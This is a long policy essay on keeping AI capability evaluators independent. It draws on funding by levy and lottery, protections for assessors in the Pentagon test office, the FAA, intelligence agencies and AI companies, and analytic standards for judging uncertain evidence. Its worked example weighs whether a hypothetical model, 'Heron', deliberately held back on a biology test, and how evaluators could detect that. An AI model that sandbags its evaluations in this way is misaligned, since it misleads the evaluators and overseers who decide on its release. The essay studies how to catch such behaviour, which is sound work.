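Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they evaluate without burdening taxpayers. They discuss a fund with separate rules for collecting the money, choosing qualified evaluators and paying them. (Kalkar and Chowdhury both work at Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and might benefit from such a fund.)

Heron's evaluation could be paid for by a fund that collects a yearly levy from every large developer, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing. When Heron was ready for testing, the fund would draw an evaluator at random from those qualified in cybersecurity, leaving out any with shares in the company or close family there. It would pay a flat fee high enough to cover proper elicitation. A second evaluator would then repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, and the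 fund would give less work to evaluators whose results kept failing to match. Heron's maker could object to an evaluator for a stated security reason, but it couldn't pick the replacement.

The shortage of skilled evaluators makes random assignment harder than it was in Gujarat. If only three groups can test a model for cyber capability, each will work with the same few developers repeatedly, and a lottery would do little to break up friendships. It would still stop a developer from punishing a harsh report by hiring someone else. A fund could also pay to train new groups, which no developer has much reason to do on its own.

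Whoever appoints the fund's board could bring back the conflict of interest. If developers appoint it, they will again be choosing their evaluators, though indirectly. If the government appoints it, officials who want American models released quickly could fill the list with lenient evaluators, and officials who dislike a particular company could fill it with harsh ones. Fixed terms for board members and a published record of every draw would make this interference easier to see.

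Financial regulation offers a discouraging precedent. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken under which a board would have assigned rating agencies to new complex securities, so that banks could no longer choose a lenient one. The final law replaced the amendment with a study, the Securities and Exchange Commission never created the board, and issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

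Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. It could try some of the Gujarat package on its next model, before any government acts. It could ask the AI Evaluator Forum to choose the evaluators by lot. It could also pay their fees into an account it doesn't control and let a second group repeat a fifth of the tests.

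## Protecting in-house and government assessors from removal

A developer that dislikes an outside evaluator's report can decline to invite the evaluator back. It has far more power over its own evaluators, because it sets their pay and headcount and can fire them. Government testers also report to someone, usually a minister or cabinet secretary with views about the AI industry.

### Bosses, budgets and signatures

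Suppose Heron's maker hires an engineer to lead its assessments. If she reports to the product chief, a "reached" finding delays her own boss's launch. Reporting to the head of research is only a little better, since researchers also want people to use what they have built. It is probably safest for her to report to the chief executive and have a standing right to meet the board's independent directors without him. Similarly, the chief risk officer of a large American bank must report to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board.

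The assessor's budget matters as much as who she reports to. A company that would not dare fire her can still give her only two staff and one copy of the simulated network, and she will then miss much of what Heron can do.

A company can protect an in-house assessor by letting only the board dismiss her and requiring it to record its reasons. Her pay can compromise her independence just as the threat of dismissal can, but less visibly. If she holds a lot of company shares, a finding that delays the launch may cost her money no matter who she reports to.

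An assessor whom nobody can remove may be slow, wrong or hostile to the product, so executives need a legitimate way to disagree with her. Requiring every override to be written and signed gives them one. Britain has long used this method for public spending. When a department's top civil servant objects that a plan is poor value for money, the minister can go ahead only by signing a written direction, which the government normally publishes. In April 2022 the Home Office's top official objected that he lacked evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter enough people to justify the cost. The home secretary, Priti Patel, signed a direction and the plan went ahead, and the official stayed in his job for almost three more years.

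### The Pentagon's test office

Congress went further than this for weapons. In 1983 it created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions when ordinary troops use them. Until then the armed services had largely judged their own tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, supported the change. In its June 1983 testimony, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, GAO warned that pressures such as a weapon's national priority and special-interest lobbying kept decision-makers from weighing test results properly. The summaries that reached Congress also left out weaknesses.

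The office had sponsors from both parties, as one of them recalled in the Congressional Record (1995) while opposing an attempt to abolish it. The Senate had approved its creation 91 to 5, after scandals that included malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section, which establishes the post, addresses most of the choices that Heron's maker faces. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, "solely on the basis of fitness", and can remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director can communicate directly with the defense secretary without anyone else's approval, is independent of the officials who buy weapons, and has access to all the Pentagon's test records. The office has its own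 line in the president's budget.

The director has two other powers that matter even more. Operational tests of a major weapon can't begin until the director approves the plan in writing, and the weapon can't go into full production until the first round of tests is complete. The director then reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Under the U.S. Code, that report must reach Congress "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as it reached the secretary, so the secretary can disagree with the findings but can't change them before Congress sees them.

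These powers did little at first. The office had no permanent director until April 1985 and was understaffed for years. GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988) examined six weapons and found incomplete or inaccurate statements in every official report the office had sent to Congress about them. Although the office was independent and reported directly to Congress, its errors consistently made the weapons or the tests look better than the facts justified, as the Pentagon would have liked.

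By the 1990s the office was much tougher. For GAO's *Impact of DOD's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (1997), auditors studied 13 weapons and found that the office had pushed for more testing, or more realistic testing, often over the services' objections. These are four of the cases:

| Weapon | What the tests found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Javelin antitank missile | After soldiers had carried them in the field, some missiles failed to leave the launch tube | The Army redesigned the faulty part |
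| M1A2 tank | The turret moved and a machine gun fired without a command | Full production approved; the Army fixed the faults after a failed retest |
| C-17 transport aircraft | Turbulence from planes in close formation could collapse paratroopers' parachutes | Full production approved; the Army had still not allowed such drops in 1997 |
| Joint STARS radar aircraft | It met 18 of 71 performance criteria | Full production approved, with more testing ordered |

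The fault came to light because the office had insisted that soldiers carry the Javelin before firing it. On Joint STARS, the office objected that the Air Force had recorded "nothing significant to report" when terrain had blocked the radar and the crew could see nothing.

Three of the four went into full production anyway. That is legitimate, if sometimes unwise, because the Pentagon accepted a risk that Congress could read about. The evidence for the office's value has limits, though, because GAO had no comparison group of weapons without this oversight and had supported the office from the start. The services also complained that much of the extra testing was unnecessary or more than they could afford, and a few of those complaints may have been right. But GAO found that even the heads of the services' own test agencies wanted the office to stay independent. The agencies' staff said it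 was easier to voice unpopular views when the office backed them.

### How the cuts got around the law

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He put its senior civilian leaders on leave, stopped its contractor support and gave the director's duties to a Navy testing official. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), justified the changes by citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

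The office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the cut, but only 82 civilians worked there, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). It later shortened its list of weapons to oversee from 265 to 173. Even so, the load rose from about 3.2 programs for each civilian in the office to 5.8 for each remaining post. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff said they now had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months. The staff warned that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, but this was not a finding that any had done so.

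The timing of the cuts made people suspicious. Bertrand's *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* reported that at the end of April the office had told the Pentagon it would oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. A Pentagon spokesman told CNN that the cuts had "nothing to do with Golden Dome". Global Defence Technology's *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E* reported a slightly weaker denial from Hegseth, who told the Senate that the concerns were "not specific to Golden Dome" and came from years of needless delay. His explanation is plausible, because the services had made that complaint since at least the 1990s. The order of events is a reason to ask for the internal studies behind the decision, which lawmakers were still requesting in August 2026.

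None of the 1983 protections covered what Hegseth did. The president must explain removing a director, but the office had no Senate-confirmed director, and Hegseth removed the staff below that position. The law already required "sufficient" staff but gave no number. A defense secretary may accept more risk for speed, but cutting the testers means that some of those risks will not be recorded.

Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the secretary still judges what is enough. The Pentagon also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July 2026 it had taken the office's unclassified annual reports off its public website. The Ukrainian news story *Пентагон закрив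 доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (24 Канал, 2026) reports that the stated reason was a fear that adversaries would mine them with AI. The lawmakers wrote that Congress had always intended the reports to be public, but the statute requires only that Congress get an unclassified version.

### Boeing's deputies

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to choose these employees, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the manufacturer selected and managed them. Boeing eventually had about 1,500 of these employees, while the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff.

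The Boeing employees who assessed aircraft on the FAA's behalf depended on Boeing for their careers. When Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, 39% of those who answered perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures became public only because a whistleblower gave the survey to the House transportation committee, which was investigating the 737 MAX.

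Two of those aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. In both cases software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The committee's final report, in September 2020, described a simulator session in 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found several cases in which the FAA's deputies at Boeing had not told the FAA something important they knew about the aircraft. It also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists, for example about protecting the rudder cables from engine debris.

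The survey can't show that pressure caused the crashes, but Congress thought the arrangement dangerous enough to change. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each new deputy, gives deputies a direct contact at the agency, and lets the FAA fine managers who interfere with them. In 2021 the FAA asked 32 of Boeing's deputies about their work, and about 35% reported pressure or problems with their independence. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 52%, so the result can't establish whether matters had improved since 2016. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the unit and made interference harder. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decided who would be furloughed first.

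### A chairman in his last job

Protecting assessors from dismissal does little to stop the hope of promotion from influencing them. To address this, Lord Butler's inquiry into the Iraq intelligence asked for a chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee who was used to dealing with ministers at a very senior level, beyond influence, and "thus probably in his last post".

Two months before Butler reported, the government announced that John Scarlett, the chairman who oversaw the Iraq dossier, would be the next head of MI6. Nobody has shown that this was a reward, but the appointment made the problem easy to see. The government accepted Butler's advice but followed it unevenly. Scarlett's successor, William Ehrman, left after about a year to become ambassador to China. The next two chairmen, Sir Richard Mottram and Alex Allan, fitted Butler's description much better, since both had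 run departments and retired from the civil service after serving as chairman. Mottram also had policy duties, which the government separated from the chairman's job in 2007.

The advice never became law, so each prime minister can choose whether to follow it. It is still worth copying because it takes few resources. An AI company could appoint a lead assessor who is near the end of their career, pay them a fixed salary and rule out a later move into product management.

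### The Venezuela assessment

Written standards require the work of American intelligence analysts to be objective and independent of political considerations. Congress ordered these standards in 2004, after the intelligence failures over September 11 and Iraq, and they were severely tested in 2025.

Days after Trump took office, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. Curlee, then on the National Security Council staff, passed on the request and noticed that its wording closely matched the legal test in the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The intelligence council answered in February that such direction was unlikely. In March, Trump invoked the act anyway to deport alleged members of the gang.

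Emails show that after the press reported the council's finding, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the council to revise the assessment so that it could not be "used against the DNI or POTUS". Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* describes the April revision as softer in wording but with the same main judgment. FBI analysts partly disagreed, believing that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members to migrate. It is normal to ask analysts to reconsider an assessment, but doing so because of how opponents might use it is pressure.

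The revised version became public in early May. Within days Gabbard fired the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, and his deputy. Her deputy chief of staff said Gabbard had removed the "Biden holdovers" for "politicizing intelligence". Gabbard also moved the council from CIA headquarters to her own. In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, the intelligence scholar Betts reports that a spokesperson said the move would end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, while critics saw it as a way to impose discipline. Officials never publicly identified a flaw in the Venezuela assessment that would support their charge against Collins and his deputy.

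The standards protected at least the assessment's main judgment, but they did not protect the people who wrote it, and the next chairman will know this.

In August 2025 Hegseth fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Two months earlier, a leaked preliminary assessment from the agency, marked "low confidence", had suggested that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites did less damage than Trump claimed. Officials said only that Hegseth had lost confidence in Kruse. Curlee states as fact that the assessment was the reason. That is quite likely, but unlike in the Venezuela case, the evidence is the timing and the lack of any other explanation.

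### Nineteen withdrawn reports

A government can retract a finding after people have read it. On February 20, 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports from the previous decade. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had selected them, and a review led by Ratcliffe's deputy agreed. The CIA (2026) said the reports fell short of the agency's standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration".

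The CIA released redacted versions of three of the retracted reports. They covered women's role in recruiting white extremists, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the retractions. He said he had been sending back such reports for years because they contained "no intelligence", according to CNN's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026).

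It is fair to ask, as Cotton's complaint does, whether these subjects deserved the agency's time, but choosing the wrong subject is different from distorting the conclusions. Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive, read the three reports and argued in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that they made clear judgments, cited their evidence and recommended no policy. He agreed with other former officials that the reports reflected the policy priorities of their time, but wrote that a report's topic is not by itself evidence of politicization. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's leading Democrat, objected to who had judged the reports, saying in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that such decisions belonged to intelligence professionals, not to a board of political appointees.

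The board rejected 19 of the 300 reports it audited, or about 6%, which would be an unremarkable share if the 300 were a fair sample. Even The Federalist's *CIA yanks 19 docs compromised by leftist activism* (2026), which approved of the decision, noted that nobody had explained how the board chose which reports to audit. A sound audit would have drawn the reports at random, hidden the dates and the president in office where possible, and published the error found in each one. Without these steps, neither outsiders nor analysts can tell whether the board was enforcing a standard or purging unwelcome subjects.

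### What the law could add

Curlee wants Congress to require a written reason for every retraction, sent to the intelligence committees with any dissents attached. She also wants written notice when someone removes the council's chairman. Betts suggests fixed terms for the heads of national intelligence and the CIA, so that they would not change with each president.

Recent removals suggest that notice requirements and fixed terms offer weak protection. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals broke the law, but did not give the inspectors general their jobs back. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but Trump fired James Comey less than four years into his. A fixed term makes an early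 removal more noticeable, but doesn't prevent it if the president is willing to accept the attention.

The rule that the Pentagon tester's report must go to Congress unchanged is sturdier, because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a job. Firing the author doesn't retract a report that Congress already has. The tester still needs enough staff to write the report, though.

### Safety teams inside AI companies

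AI companies' assessors have fewer protections than any of these officials. No regulator deputizes them, and most American employees can lose their jobs without a stated reason.

OpenAI has often reorganized its safety staff. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left as the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a new vice president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

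In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. The Next Web added the denial to its own article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. Both sides agree that senior people in existing teams now handle the separate risks, which is the most important fact, but they disagree about whether what remains is a Preparedness team.

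Specialists who work beside the engineers may learn of problems sooner than a central team, whose warnings can end up filed and ignored. But they may also find it harder to call a colleague's model dangerous. A risk that spans two subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to speed up its own development, also needs someone whose job is to combine the findings.

OpenAI's later decisions count against the most pessimistic interpretation. It gave Astra a Critical cyber rating and dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so unwelcome findings can emerge under the new structure. But there hasn't yet been a case in which Jain wanted to stop a model and her superiors didn't. OpenAI could prepare for one by publishing who can dismiss her, who sets her budget and whether she can take a finding to the board's safety committee on her own. That committee can halt a release under terms that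 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025.

Two of OpenAI's rivals have put founders in similar roles. In October 2024 Anthropic put Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, in charge of carrying out its safety policy, and under that version of the policy he and the chief executive made the final determinations. Google DeepMind has a safety council on highly capable AI led by Shane Legg, one of its founders. A founder is hard to fire and has direct access to the chief executive. But founders usually own a lot of stock, and Kaplan was also in charge of the science whose results he had to judge. His position was close to the dual role of the product chief who signs determinations, though he is more safety-minded. A company that relies on a founder's character should still have someone else sign the assessment, so that any override by the founder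 is visible.

### The government institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI testing institutes in November 2023, but neither institute started with legal protection comparable to that of the Pentagon's test director. The two governments could change the institutes' names, duties and budgets without a vote, and soon did.

The British institute is part of the science department, which also tries to attract AI companies to the country. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. On the same day the department announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The new focus was defensible, and the institute has kept publishing alarming results about American models. Its staff are civil servants, so a minister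 can't easily sack one for a finding but could shrink or redirect the team, much as Hegseth did at the Pentagon.

The American institute is more exposed. It is part of the Commerce Department and grew out of an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Its first director left within weeks. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also tasked it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This advocacy conflicts with its testing, because a finding that an American model is dangerous would help the foreign regulators the center is supposed to resist.

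In September 2025 the center found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The center published its method and others had reached similar conclusions, so the finding may well have been correct. A harder test of the center's independence would be an equally blunt public report on a leading American model that the administration wanted released.

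Congress and Parliament could borrow the best parts of the 1983 law. Each institute would send its assessments to a legislative committee in the form the minister received them, with secret details in an annex, and the minister could attach a signed disagreement. The events of May 2025 suggest that the law should also set a minimum number of technical staff, instead of a "sufficient" number, and require the minister to explain any large cut before it takes effect.

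## Writing the assessment to analytic standards

Even if nobody can fire Heron's lead assessor or cut her budget, she can still write that the model "poses limited biological risk at this time", and no later event could show that she was wrong. An executive can also soften such vague wording a little further without contradicting any evidence. The written standards that Congress ordered for intelligence analysts after the Iraq failures exist partly to prevent such sentences.

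### What Directive 203 requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which covers analytic tradecraft, the rules and techniques analysts use to reason from evidence and state uncertainty. The main text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), replaced a 2007 version. Later amendments dealt mostly with training and the official who hears analysts' complaints. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists them.

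Analysts must describe where their evidence came from and what affects its reliability, including its age and the chance that someone is deceiving them. They must also distinguish evidence from assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must explain what follows if the assumption is false. Heron's cyber assessment, for example, depends on the assumption that the simulated network resembles a real company's.

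The directive also requires analysts to consider other plausible explanations and to list signs that would make each one more or less likely. When a judgment differs from an earlier one, they have to explain why. Under that rule, whoever raised the estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons from "100 tons or less" to a possible 500 would have had to explain the change.

For probabilities, analysts must use a fixed set of terms:

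| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A misunderstanding from 1961 shows why this helps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in a report that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant about a 30% chance and thought readers would take "fair" as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

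The scale is too coarse for some AI risks. It goes no lower than 1%, but a company deciding whether to release a model that might help someone start an epidemic would want to know whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%. An AI assessor should therefore give a number as well as a term.

Analysts may not state a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Probability describes how likely the event is, and confidence describes how good the evidence is. For example, you can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Heron's assessor broke this rule when she concluded, with moderate confidence, that the model could probably take over an unguarded network. She could have written: "Heron is likely (about 70%) to be able to take over an unguarded mid-sized network. Our confidence in this estimate is moderate, because we saw only ten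 attempts on one simulated network."

### Three explanations for a failed test

The CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised the best-known technique for weighing alternative explanations, the eight-step Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Suppose Heron answers 31 of 100 questions correctly on a test about fixing failed laboratory procedures, while biologists average 60. The company would like to report that Heron lacks dangerous biological skills.

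The assessor first writes down every explanation that could be true. Heron may lack the skill, the elicitation may have been weak, or Heron may have recognized a test and held back on purpose. She then lists the evidence in a table with one column for each explanation, and scores how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

| Evidence | Lacks the skill | Weak elicitation | Held back |
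|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 31, against 60 for biologists | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Scored 85 on harmless laboratory questions of similar difficulty, with the same tools | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| Two more days of work on prompts and tools added only 3 points | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Brief training on 50 solved examples raised the score to 57 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Its written reasoning never mentions a test or holding back | +1 | +1 | −1 |

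In the fourth step she removes any evidence that fits all three explanations equally well. That includes the low score, since Heron would have scored badly under any of them. This is probably the most useful step in the exercise, because the low score is what the company wanted to put in its announcement.

Next she adds up only the negative scores. "Lacks the skill" gets −3, "weak elicitation" −2 and "held back" −1, so she tentatively concludes that Heron held back. She then checks how easily that conclusion could change. If she trusted Heron's written reasoning more and changed that −1 to −2, "held back" would tie with "weak elicitation". In the seventh step she reports how likely all three explanations are. Finally, she lists what to watch for. For example, if Heron did much better when evaluators disguised the questions as ordinary customer work, that would be strong evidence that it had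 been holding back.

The scoring has a serious flaw because it leaves out how likely each explanation was to begin with. Suppose that before the test the assessor thought there was a 60% chance that Heron lacked the skill, a 35% chance that the elicitation would be too weak and a 5% chance that Heron would hold back. Suppose also that the evidence as a whole is twice as likely under weak elicitation as under lack of skill, and eight times as likely under holding back. Multiplying the starting probabilities by 1, 2 and 8 gives 0.60, 0.70 and 0.40. Dividing by their total, 1.70, gives about 35% for lack of skill, 41% for weak elicitation and 24% for holding back.

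So probability theory and Heuer's scoring rank different hypotheses first on similar evidence. Both indicate that Heron may well have more skill than it showed, which is what matters most to the determination.

### Experiments on Heuer's technique

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the technique a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Researchers have since tested it several times, mostly with disappointing results.

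In an early experiment, reported in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues gave 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence about a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. Half of the employees used the technique. Participants tended to give more weight to evidence that fitted what they already believed. Among the 12 with no experience of intelligence analysis, the technique reduced this bias a lot. The correlation between their earlier beliefs and later ratings of evidence was 0.19 with the technique and 0.77 without it. Among the 12 with experience, it made no significant difference. These comparisons are between groups of five and seven people, so even the positive result is uncertain. The study appeared again in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author, and people sometimes cite the two versions as if they were separate experiments.

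Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) ran a stronger test in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use the technique or to work however they liked. The analysts judged how likely a captive was to belong to each of four invented tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues such as his age and language. The correct probabilities could be calculated from the numbers provided. Analysts using the technique were off by 26 percentage points on average and the others by 21, a difference that could easily be chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% for those using the technique and 154% for the others.

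Analysts who used the technique were much better at judging which clues were useful, but this didn't make their conclusions more accurate.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, analysed the same 50 analysts' written work, so their paper adds detail but not a second experiment. Nine of the 25 trained analysts picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained ones who gave an answer. Only three of the trained analysts took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the untrained, and only five of the trained analysts followed Heuer's rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. The experiment arguably tested what analysts do after half a day of training rather than the method Heuer designed, but an AI company would also be relying on busy people with that much training.

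In a 2019 experiment, Martha Whitesmith tested the version that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches, using a scenario adapted from the prewar intelligence on Iraq. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. Her study was small, with less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In their own, much larger experiment, Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which the evidence was uncertain, as real evidence usually is, and again found no advantage.

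Even the layout of Heuer's table may be wrong. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found no reduction in confirmation bias among students and staff who saw evidence in that layout, but some reduction with the rows and columns swapped. In a separate study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts they tested didn't show the bias.

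All of these experiments tested honest error and bias. No participant had a boss who wanted the captive to belong to a particular tribe, so we can't tell from the results whether the technique makes a conclusion harder to manipulate. Heuer recommended it for controversial issues because it leaves an audit trail, and this may be its main value to an AI assessor. If someone changes a score in Heron's table after a call from the chief executive, dated copies will show which one. But changing one score by one point was enough to remove the unwelcome winner, and an assessor under pressure would soon find that score. I would still list the explanations and remove useless evidence, but I wouldn't add up the scores.

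### Numbers, averages and second readers

The evidence is better for writing down probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 numerical probability forecasts that one intelligence unit had made over about six years. In 94% of them, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. They were too cautious, especially on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Because the forecasts were numerical, the researchers could correct for this afterward, for example by treating "three in four" as "nine in ten". The correction cut the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened from about 13 percentage points to about 5.

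The study had no comparison group that used only words, so it can't show that numbers made the analysts more accurate. Some of the questions may also have been easy. The researchers excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened, and anyone drafting a determination risks the same problem. Still, most reports on dangerous AI capabilities couldn't be checked this way at all.

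Combining several people's judgments also helps. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the four tribes, which it didn't do for random numbers. Averaging only two or three analysts achieved most of the reduction in error.

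*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* provides evidence for teamwork from a much larger sample of 743 people, who made more than 150,000 forecasts of world events over two years. Training in probability and working in teams that discussed their reasons were among the main predictors of accuracy.

Separate estimates might also be harder to change under pressure, because an executive who wanted a lower number would have to persuade several people who had already written theirs down. None of these studies tested this.

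A company could also have a reviewer grade its assessments against Directive 203, but one reviewer isn't enough. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people grade 64 reports with a scoring guide adapted from ODNI's. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, a single grader's reliability was 0.37, which counts as poor. The average of three graders reached 0.61, and the average of all 15 reached 0.90. The graders were humanities postgraduates with two hours of training, so professional reviewers might do better, although real intelligence reports are also harder to judge.

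Inconsistent reviewing matters for politicization because it makes a standard easy to enforce selectively. When the CIA withdrew its 19 reports, it used the directive's wording about political independence. If a single reviewer's grade is that unreliable, an official who wants to get rid of a report can probably find somebody who thinks it falls short.

### The burden of proof

An assessor can state a careful probability and still lose the argument if the people in the room have already settled who has to prove what. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch *Challenger* the next morning because freezing weather was forecast. The rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints had suffered their worst damage on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, and the engineers didn't want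 to launch below that temperature.

NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave way, and the company recommended the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

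Lund later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that Thiokol normally had to show NASA it was ready to fly. That night its staff found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. The managers treated the launch as the default, without anyone announcing a change in the rule, so any gap in the engineers' evidence counted in favor of launching.

The engineers also had better evidence than they realized. The participants in the discussion had considered temperature only for flights with O-ring damage, and those flights had launched on warm days as well as cold ones. The commission added the flights without damage. All four launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage would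 be about 1 in 300 (35/10,626).

The British military made a less obvious version of the same mistake. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a document that is supposed to argue from evidence that a machine is safe enough to use. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but the military and its outside adviser still approved it.

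An AI company that has released several models without a disaster can easily make the same assumption. "We found no evidence that Heron helps novices make weapons" can be true even if nobody looked very hard. This wording also makes the evaluators responsible for proving danger, when the company should have to show that the risk is low.

Nobody can prove a complicated machine completely safe, so a company that demanded proof would never release anything. The company therefore has to decide in advance how high a chance it will accept that a model has reached a capability threshold. It might treat the threshold as reached unless the assessors put that chance below 10%. The assessors then only have to estimate the chance, and executives who find 10% too strict can argue openly for a different number without changing the estimate.

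### How AI companies argue

In 2025 critics complained that developers' reports mostly didn't support their claims about safety. The reports usually didn't explain how the scores led to the conclusion. For example, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. It reported four tests of its o3 model, which did well on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why it thought o3 was still below the threshold, or what score would have changed its mind.

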